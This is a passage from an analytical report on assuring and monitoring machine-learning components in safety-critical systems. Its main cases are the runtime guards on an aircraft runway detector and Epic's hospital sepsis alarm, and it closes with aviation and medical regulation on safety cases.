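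Paterson and colleagues revised the deployment stage to give more weight to a system's whole working life. Engineers now record their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, check them on the installed system, and plan how to detect later violations. One kind of monitoring measures the component's performance in use against its safety requirements, and another checks whether those requirements are still suitable. For example, when hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers discovered a hazard they had missed during design. The tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

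SMIRK's guard, like other guards, would not provide the first kind of monitoring by itself. Paterson and colleagues list that kind of monitoring as an open problem, along with defining precise metrics for safety requirements. They also stress that AMLAS covers only the learned component and that developers must combine it with guidance on the whole system.

AMLAS does not directly fit every kind of machine learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it for programs that learn by trial and error and so generate their own training data. They replace its three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. When such a program controls a whole vehicle, its requirements are largely the same as the vehicle's. Their simulated delivery vehicle, for instance, must reach its destination with a probability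 of at least 0.6. This avoids the difficult step of deriving a detector's allowed error rate from a hazard, but engineers then have to judge whole sequences of actions instead of single images.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends work on safety cases to driving systems built on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving commands. It lists SMIRK among the existing safety cases for learned driving components. These models may have no separate pedestrian detector, in which case engineers could not set a limit on missed pedestrians as SMIRK's developers did.

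## Measuring three guards on an aircraft's runway detector

An aircraft that lands by camera has to find the runway in each image before it can work out its own position. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put three guards around a neural network that finds the runway, then counted how many of the network's errors and how many of its correct outputs each guard rejected.

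The network is a small version of YOLO. Its training images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio, taken from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public collection of landing views. The stated operating domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone runs from about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres along the approach. It allows 4 degrees to either side and a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and it limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

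Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They kept all images of a runway in the same set because they are so alike that splitting them would have leaked information from training into validation. The main test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways, including some from outside the cone.

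### How each guard decides

The domain guard runs first and rejects an image if any value of the aircraft's position or attitude falls outside the cone. Engineers can verify such fixed rules by ordinary methods. LARD has no data on weather or light, so the guard doesn't check them. It would accept an image taken in fog, even though fog is outside the stated domain.

The guard's position data came from LARD's records, which is equivalent to having perfect sensors. In service the data would come from something like GPS, even though the camera system exists to calculate the aircraft's position. The guard can work with a much rougher position than a landing needs, but if GPS fails, the aircraft loses the guard when it most needs the camera.

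The image guard checks for out-of-distribution images. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Dario and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and set its accepted range by cutting off the extremes, for example at 1%. The guard rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its range.

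The model guard runs last and looks for signs of error inside the network. For every correct detection in the training images, Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output. They sorted these records into groups and defined a "box" for each group as the range that each value covers within it. In use, the guard rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

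### Three measures with one denominator

The measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form that Dario and colleagues use, n is the number of test images, and an output is wrong if the network misses the runway or reports one that isn't there:

- **Safety gain** = wrong outputs that the guard rejects ÷ n
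- **Residual hazard** = wrong outputs that the guard lets through ÷ n
- **Availability cost** = correct outputs that the guard rejects ÷ n

Dario and colleagues describe safety gain as the proportion of dangerous images that the guard filters out, which suggests dividing by the number of dangerous images. But their formulas for all three measures divide by the total number of images. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's own error rate, so whether a safety gain of 0.1 is excellent or poor depends on that rate.

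With all three guards running, the safety gain was 0.097, the residual hazard 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. Out of 1,000 images, the network gets 202 wrong and 798 right. The guards reject 97 of the wrong outputs and let 105 through. They also reject 311 of the correct outputs, leaving 487.

Dario and colleagues summarise this as rejecting about 50% of the sources of error while reducing availability by about 0.3. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the errors and the second is a share of all images. The guards rejected 48% of the wrong outputs and 39% of the correct ones.

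### Results on ordinary images

The table gives the results per 1,000 images for each guard and combination.

| Guards in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 20% | 19% |
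| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 20% | 8% |
| Domain and image | 74 | 127 | 275 | 37% | 34% |
| Domain and model | 74 | 127 | 203 | 37% | 25% |
| Image and model | 71 | 131 | 202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 48% | 39% |

A guard that rejected images at random would have the same figure in each of the last two columns. The domain guard rejected 205 of every 1,000 images and caught 46 errors, where 205 images picked at random would include about 41. The image guard caught 41 errors, where random rejection would catch 39. With 2,212 test images, differences of that size could easily be luck. Only the model guard clearly did better than chance, catching 40 errors where random rejection would catch 21.

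Dario and colleagues note that the gains from combined guards come close to the sum of the separate gains, and take this to demonstrate that the guards complement each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guards that rejected images at random, independently of one another, would also produce gains that nearly add up. On ordinary images, with only the domain and model guards, 127 of the 723 accepted outputs are wrong (17.6%). Adding the image guard removes another 131 outputs and leaves 105 wrong among 592 (17.7%), so the system answers less often but no more reliably.

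The domain guard's job is to keep the network within the conditions its makers intended, whether or not the network would have worked outside them, so rejecting a correct output from outside the cone is arguably no loss. But the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and nearly 20% of those inside, so the boundary made little difference to its accuracy.

Dario and colleagues report that the network found 78.1% of the runways and was wrong on 20.2% of images. These figures are inconsistent, because every image shows exactly one runway, so the network should have been wrong on at least 21.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area covered by the two together, while the usual threshold is 50%. Some of the detections counted as errors are therefore runways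 that the network found but outlined imprecisely.

### The ranking changes on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the 2,212 images with excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or random noise. They applied each to every image at three levels of severity, producing 33,180 images. They left out the domain guard because the position data stayed the same. The next table gives some of the results per 1,000 images.

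| Images | Network wrong | Image guard: wrong / correct rejected | Model guard: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 202 | 41 / 150 | 40 / 66 |
| Light fog | 242 | 89 / 311 | 50 / 76 |
| Heavy fog | 293 | 281 / 666 | 80 / 90 |
| Medium defocus blur | 421 | 421 / 579 | 94 / 116 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 / 134 | 62 / 108 |
| Light noise | 319 | 319 / 679 | 39 / 114 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 / 184 | 47 / 85 |

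On ordinary images, the model guard caught as many errors as the image guard at less than half the cost. On corrupted images, the image guard caught more errors in 14 of the 15 conditions, often by a wide margin.

Much of that success came from the image guard rejecting every image in five conditions, so that no error could get through. Under light noise it rejected all but two in 1,000 images, although the network would have got 68% of them right. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because these corruptions are relatively rare in practice. That may be true of a faulty camera, but the frequency of fog depends on the airport.

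Medium frosted blur was the exception. It nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the image guard rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as when they were clean. The blur evidently changes brightness, saturation, edges and entropy too little to push them outside the guard's accepted ranges.

The model guard had the opposite trouble with heavy noise, where it rejected 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the guard. Missing detections are a likely and more specific cause. The guard examines the detections the network reports, so it presumably has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the network reports none. That would matter on clean images too. The network's precision there implies about 118 false detections per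 1,000 images, so at least 100 of the missed runways came with no detection at all.

Which guard is better therefore depends on how often each condition occurs. If 1% of images have heavy noise and the rest are ordinary, then per 1,000 images the image guard misses about 159 errors and the model guard about 168, but the image guard rejects 84 more correct outputs. Choosing between them requires knowing how often a camera on a real aircraft produces heavily noisy images, as well as how the guards are designed.

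### Unfamiliar inputs and model errors

The image guard targets unfamiliar images, and the model guard targets wrong outputs. Researchers had often treated these as the same problem before Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

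The point at which images become "unfamiliar" is also unclear. One of their networks classified 94% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80% when they doubled the brightness of the photographs, 55% when they tripled it, and 38% when they quadrupled it. Someone has to decide which of these sets counts as out-of-distribution, and the guard's score depends on that decision. No such decision is needed to check whether the network classified a picture correctly, at least when the test images have labels.

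Their main experiment measured how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would add. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained kinds of object the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures altered by an attacker. They tried each of the 27 combinations with two networks. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a guard that rejected exactly those.

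Even the perfect guard missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests with new kinds of object, which should be the easiest case because the network cannot name them correctly. It did worse on distorted and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% of errors that the perfect guard misses could be much higher in use, where unknown objects may be rarer than in the test. A network that is right on 93% of familiar images, tested on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 showing unknown objects, makes 70 errors on the first group and 1,000 on the second. The perfect guard catches 1,000 of these 1,070 errors, or 93%. With only 100 unknown objects for every 1,000 familiar images, it catches 100 of 170 errors, or 59%. Many test sets are half unfamiliar images, which makes this kind of guard look more effective than it would be with fewer unknown objects.

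Guérin and colleagues then compared six real guards across all 54 combinations of data and network, and the two ways of scoring ranked the guards differently. A box guard, the type that Dario and colleagues later used as their model guard, caught the largest share of the networks' errors. Scoring the guards only on how well they spotted unfamiliar images would not have shown this.

They also found an easy way to improve a guard, which is to leave out the training examples that the network gets wrong. Developers usually fit a guard to all the training data, which teaches it to accept the signs of an error. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these outliers made the boxes much larger. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors that a simple box guard caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The runway study's model guard uses this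 method.

Unfamiliar inputs still matter in testing. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a guard may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another, as both runway guards did. They want developers to test the guard against every threat that the safety analysis identifies.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

Researchers often rate a guard by its average performance over all possible thresholds, so they don't have to choose one. A high average means a good threshold exists, but engineers may not be able to find it before the system encounters the threat.

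Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with 24 guards, made by combining four techniques with two kinds of network and three image collections. They exposed each guard to nine threats of the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. For each threat they chose the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in question
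- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested the guard on new examples of both familiar images and the threat. Thresholds worked best when the developers had tuned them on familiar images and the actual threat. But guards exist largely for dangers that nobody foresaw, and engineers who have examples of a threat would normally add them to the network's training data. Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers can't expect comparable results without prior knowledge of the threat, which casts doubt on many published scores.

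Adding the eight other threats didn't help, though it had seemed a promising substitute because such images are easy to collect or generate. With the best tuning method for each, familiar images alone did at least as well as a mix of familiar images and other threats. Even when the tuning set included the actual threat, adding the other eight made the threshold worse. Dang and colleagues suggest that very different threats spread the scores so widely that no single threshold suits them all. They leave open whether closely related threats would work better.

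The results also depended on the measure used to choose each guard's threshold. The researchers first used the F1 score, which combines the guard's precision with the share of errors it catches. In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a guard that rejected every image. They then tried the geometric mean, √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted), which is zero for a guard that rejects everything. It produced guards that interfered less, while a corrected version of F1 produced more cautious ones. Both balanced missed errors against wrongly rejected outputs better than the common convention of accepting 95% of correct outputs.

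The runway study's image guard takes its cut-offs only from training images, with no examples of blur or noise. This is realistic but may partly explain the guard's erratic results. If Dario and colleagues cut 1% from each end of each of the four ranges, the guard should reject at most 8% of images like those in training. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. Evidently, many views of new runways, or views from outside the cone, fall beyond the ranges.

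### From single images to a whole landing

Dario and colleagues score each image separately, but a landing produces a long series of images. In the paper that introduced the three measures, Guerin and colleagues show how much that difference can matter. They simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vehicles in front of a car, and ran the scene 53 times with various faults in the camera image. The guard checked contrast and looked for detections that appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

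The guard did well when scored image by image. It caught three quarters of the errors and rejected few correct outputs, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It did worse when the same runs were scored by what happened to the car. About 15% of runs would have ended in a collision without the guard, and it prevented only half of these. The availability cost rose to 0.8 because the car braked to a halt at the first alarm and stayed there. If false alarms occurred at random on 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames.

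A landing system might do better than this, because it could ignore a rejected image and use the next one. That works if rejections are scattered. If fog or glare causes them, they will come one after another for the whole approach, and the pilot will have to take over or abandon the landing. The published figures don't distinguish scattered rejections from consecutive ones, and the study doesn't specify what the aircraft does when a guard rejects an image.

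The simplified measures also treat a false alarm only as lost availability. In the original definition, safety gain compares what happens with and without the guard, and it can be negative. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone looking for a clear place to land in an emergency. If its guard rejects a safe spot, the drone may not find another, in which case it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The guard removed 80% of the hazard when scored on individual landing spots, but about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed. Abandoning a landing close to the ground is also risky, so a safety case for the runway system would need the original definition.

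### What a safety case could claim

The guarded system let through an error on about 10.5% of the images, but its true error rate could be higher because of chance variation. If the 2,212 images were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 12%. But the images show only 79 runways, and Dario and colleagues regard images of one runway as too similar to separate. In the worst case, where the system gets all the images of a runway right or all of them wrong, there are effectively 79 trials and the limit is about 16%. Both limits apply only to synthetic images with the same mix of positions and to this version of the network and guards. Guerin and colleagues stress that results for a guard hold only for one model in one domain.

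Dario and colleagues say that the availability they achieved is insufficient for safety-critical use. Their results are more useful for showing which claims a safety case should avoid. On ordinary images, two of the three guards were barely better than chance at finding the network's errors. From the designs alone, a reviewer could reasonably have approved all three, since each addresses a recognised threat and they run in a sensible order. A safety case might then have claimed that three complementary guards protect the network.

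A reader could fairly object that better components would have produced better numbers. Dario and colleagues wanted to illustrate a way of classifying guards and deliberately chose simple ones. The network was small and lightly trained, and they judged it by a strict standard. More advanced guards exist, and a serious aviation project would spend far more on both the network and its guards.

The objection is right about these numbers, but some of the difficulty would remain. The domain and image guards don't use the network's output, so they reject the same images however good the network is. Together they reject 349 of every 1,000 images, and if the network were perfect, all of those rejections would be false alarms. A better image guard would still be limited, because Guérin and colleagues found that even a flawless detector of unfamiliar images lets through errors on familiar ones. For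 the model guard, Terrosi and colleagues' experiment with five versions of a driving model showed that an unchanged guard's coverage can fall as the model improves, so anyone who uses a better network will have to run the test again.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence of performance as well as sound design. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". That evidence includes robustness tests, control over which version is in use, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The agency suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence includes abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will detect falling performance or a change in the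 incoming data once the system is in service.

The same paper is less strict about some AI tools, which may not need formal qualification if an organisation fully and independently verifies their outputs. These are tools that approved organisations use in their work, not equipment that lands aircraft, but the reasoning resembles the case for relying on a guard. However, guards that let through 52% of a network's errors don't fully verify its outputs.

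These expectations are not yet final. EASA warns that its concept paper of March 2024, which includes a visual landing system among its worked examples, is not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed new issue that would extend the guidance to systems that operate with no human present. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

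Two gaps in the guidance affect the runway study. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited help with turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into a precise domain for the learned component. In the runway study, 36% of training images fell outside the cone, which shows how easily the domain can fail to match those assumptions. The second gap is in how to choose a measure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that the safety assessment of the whole system must influence which performance metrics engineers use for the model. For a landing system, engineers would first assess the harm that a misplaced runway could do at a given height, and then decide how much overlap between two boxes counts as a correct detection.

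Two industry bodies are writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. According to their draft slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The runway detector meets both conditions. But the draft also goes no higher than assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, which is for failures with major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. A camera system that could steer an aircraft into the ground would need a higher level.

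## A hospital sepsis alarm that performed worse in use than its developer reported

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and staff miss cases. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software serves more than half of American patients, offers hospitals a program that flags patients who may be developing sepsis. Here the guard is itself a learned model, and it backs up hospital staff instead of another program.

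The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk. Epic set the weights using records of more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts a doctor or nurse to consider treatment. That response is the recovery action, and it depends on a busy clinician agreeing with the alarm.

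A hospital could reasonably list the alarm in a safety case as a protection against missed sepsis. It checks every patient every 15 minutes, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. A reviewer who saw only the design would find a sensible response to a recognised hazard.

### What the first version caught in Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (6.6%).

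The researchers mainly measured the alarm's AUC (area under the curve), the same ranking score that Duan used for activation monitors. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic promised customers at least 0.76 in an information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation, but the researchers measured 0.63 at Michigan.

With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%), so about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases.

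A sepsis alarm helps only if staff are not already treating the patient. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, of whom 60% received antibiotics in time anyway and about 680 did not. The alarm could therefore have helped at most 21% of the patients whom staff did not treat in time. To reach that limit, staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one who benefited.

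### Why a rare condition causes so many false alarms

In 1,000 stays like those in Michigan, 66 patients have sepsis and 934 do not. The model catches 22 of the 66 (33%) and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the patients without sepsis, which is 159 people. There are about seven false alarms for every true one because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

If the model catches a share r of cases and flags a share f of patients without sepsis, and a share p of all patients have sepsis, its precision is:

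rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

The table keeps r and f at their Michigan values and changes only how common sepsis is.

| Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | Cases caught | False alarms | Flagged patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66 | 137 | 3 |
| 66 | 22 | 159 | 8 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 167 | 26 |

At 20 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients, doubling the share of cases caught would reduce the number of patients flagged for each one with sepsis from 26 to about 14. Halving the share of patients without sepsis who are flagged would do the same. Either would be a big improvement in the model, but about 13 of every 14 flagged patients would still not have sepsis.

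The burden is heavier if staff respond to every high score instead of only the first. They would have to make 109 assessments to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next four hours, Healthcare Innovation reports. The runway guards' false alarms reduced the system's availability. In a hospital, false alarms can also make the alarm less effective, because staff who get used to dismissing alerts will dismiss some of the true ones.

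### Epic's reply, and the question of when sepsis starts

An Epic spokesperson quoted by TechTarget argued that the model is meant to find the patients who are hardest to recognise, and would probably have found 183 people whom staff might have missed. The spokesperson also objected that the study left out the fine-tuning required before a hospital uses the model, and used a threshold that "casts a wide net". Epic cited a separate study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

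The complaint about the threshold addresses only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the model would also miss more than 67% of cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on any threshold. The point about fine-tuning is stronger, since tuning might have improved the model's performance. But if a hospital has to tune the model before it works properly, the developer's figures cannot replace the hospital's own measurements. The Prisma result concerns deaths, which matter more than scores, though other changes in care could also have contributed to the reduction.

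Epic and the Michigan researchers had also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria, such as signs of organ dysfunction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, attributed the disagreement to different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis.

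The choice of definition greatly affects safety. Singh explained that Epic had developed the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A hospital wants the alarm mainly for cases that clinicians miss.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of how timing affected the model's accuracy. It covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, that fell to 62%, close to the 2021 result. With only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

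The researchers suspect that the model was picking up the clinicians' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, which appear in the record and raise the score. The alarm then warns the doctor about something the doctor has already noticed. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders the tests, and the model has less information. This is close to a common-cause failure, because whatever misleads the staff also weakens the alarm meant to back them up.

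*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in Texas, across 145,885 visits and using Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The alarm caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis alarm in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on records of its own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

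Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. All four had tuned it locally, and the data came from the period just after they began using it. To compare the sites, the researchers found, for each one, the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

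| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

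The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and this time three of the four sites matched, nearly matched or exceeded that range, while Michigan fell just below it. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

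The table also shows why one hospital's results cannot support another's safety case. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Alerts were less precise in Michigan than at MetroHealth because the model flagged four times as large a share of the patients without sepsis. This outweighed the effect of Michigan's sepsis rate, which was more than twice MetroHealth's and should have made its alerts more precise. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model has more difficulty with complex patients and with sepsis that begins in hospital.

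The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour after arrival and had no blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as cases without a warning, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. This count is harsh, since staff are probably already examining someone who has just arrived, but a claim about all sepsis patients would have to include this group.

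The definition of sepsis could still make the model look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated could not count as a miss. An alert could also prompt clinicians to place those orders, which would then make the alert count as correct. The researchers think this effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. They did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

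### Counting patients or counting alerts

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of false alarms also depends on what researchers count. The study covered 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, 3.3% of them with sepsis. The hospitals ran the new version without tuning it or showing its scores to staff. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

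The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for a patient with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for anyone else. The AUC by this method was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. But the method ignores false alerts for sepsis patients before the eight-hour window. It also makes the alarm look better because patients without sepsis had short stays. They had a median of 4.7 hours in which to set off an alarm, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

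Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the predictions hour by hour. Each hour they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This is closer to what a nurse experiences than the first method, because a nurse has to respond without knowing whether or when sepsis will begin. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Local tuning might have helped, since another study of a tuned version found an hourly AUC of 0.84.

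Many hospitals deal with excessive alerts by muting them for some hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts were silencing later ones that would have been correct. A hospital that mutes alerts therefore needs to measure the alarm's performance with the mute on.

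An overall average can also hide differences between groups, as it did with SMIRK's construction worker. At the threshold of 25, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases, so the 35% is rough, but a hospital with many young patients should not rely on the overall 62%.

### What it takes to measure an alarm locally

Published tests cover few of the hospitals that use these models. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, searched for outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 and included 22 studies covering 34 sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to evaluate the sepsis model on its own patients.

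Measuring the share of sepsis cases an alarm catches is much easier than testing an aircraft system, because sepsis is much more common than a crash. A hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to estimate that share to within about five percentage points with 95% confidence. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, that takes about 20,500 encounters, or around ten weeks of patients. A small hospital would need longer and might have to pool its data with similar hospitals.

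The hospital also has to look for sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert. Running the model first without showing its alerts to clinicians, as the Boston hospitals did, keeps the alerts from influencing diagnoses. After that, the hospital could repeat the count regularly as a safety performance indicator and review the safety case whenever it crosses a set limit.

### England's safety case standards

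England already requires safety cases for health software under two standards, described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. These documents include a clinical safety case report and a hazard log, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. DCB0160 requires hospitals and other organisations that use the software to assess and manage the risks of introducing and running it.

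Under NHS guidance, hospitals can ask for the manufacturer's safety case report and should check it for "transferred" controls, which are precautions the manufacturer leaves to the hospital. Epic's requirement that hospitals tune the model before use would be an example. The hospital remains responsible for its own assessment under DCB0160.

NHS England's account of these duties does not mention measuring a tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. A hospital could decide that its risk assessment needs this measurement, and it would struggle to judge a sepsis alarm's risk without it. But the duty as described is to manage risk through a sound process, and a hospital might believe it had met that duty by listing the alarm as a control and recording who responds to it.

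In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with people who use the standards. All the groups identified critical gaps, including in the governance of AI. They also wanted stronger monitoring after software goes into use. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies such as machine learning.

The current versions date from 2018, and health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply that also covers software suppliers, and NHS England expects these powers to be used in future revisions. Its consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The next step is a report on the responses and the proposed changes.

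### American work on measuring devices in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has described the problem but has not yet settled what to require. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can change when patients, clinical practice or the data a hospital records change. The FDA asked which measurements hospitals and manufacturers use, and what change in performance should trigger a closer look. It stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

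Comments closed on 1 December 2025. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources for monitoring. The concern about resources is fair, because the hospitals least able to afford a local study may also differ most from the sites where a developer tested its model.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months. In August 2026, the agency also asked for views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

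The most practical step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. The project is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so it will not have results soon.

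ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants hospitals to examine how people respond to AI software as well as the software itself. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), he gives the example of a clinician who must check an AI program's reading of an X-ray. The hospital also has to audit how often the clinician catches a serious error, because requiring the check does not show this. For a sepsis alarm, the equivalent audit would count how often staff who receive a correct alert examine the patient and start treatment in time.

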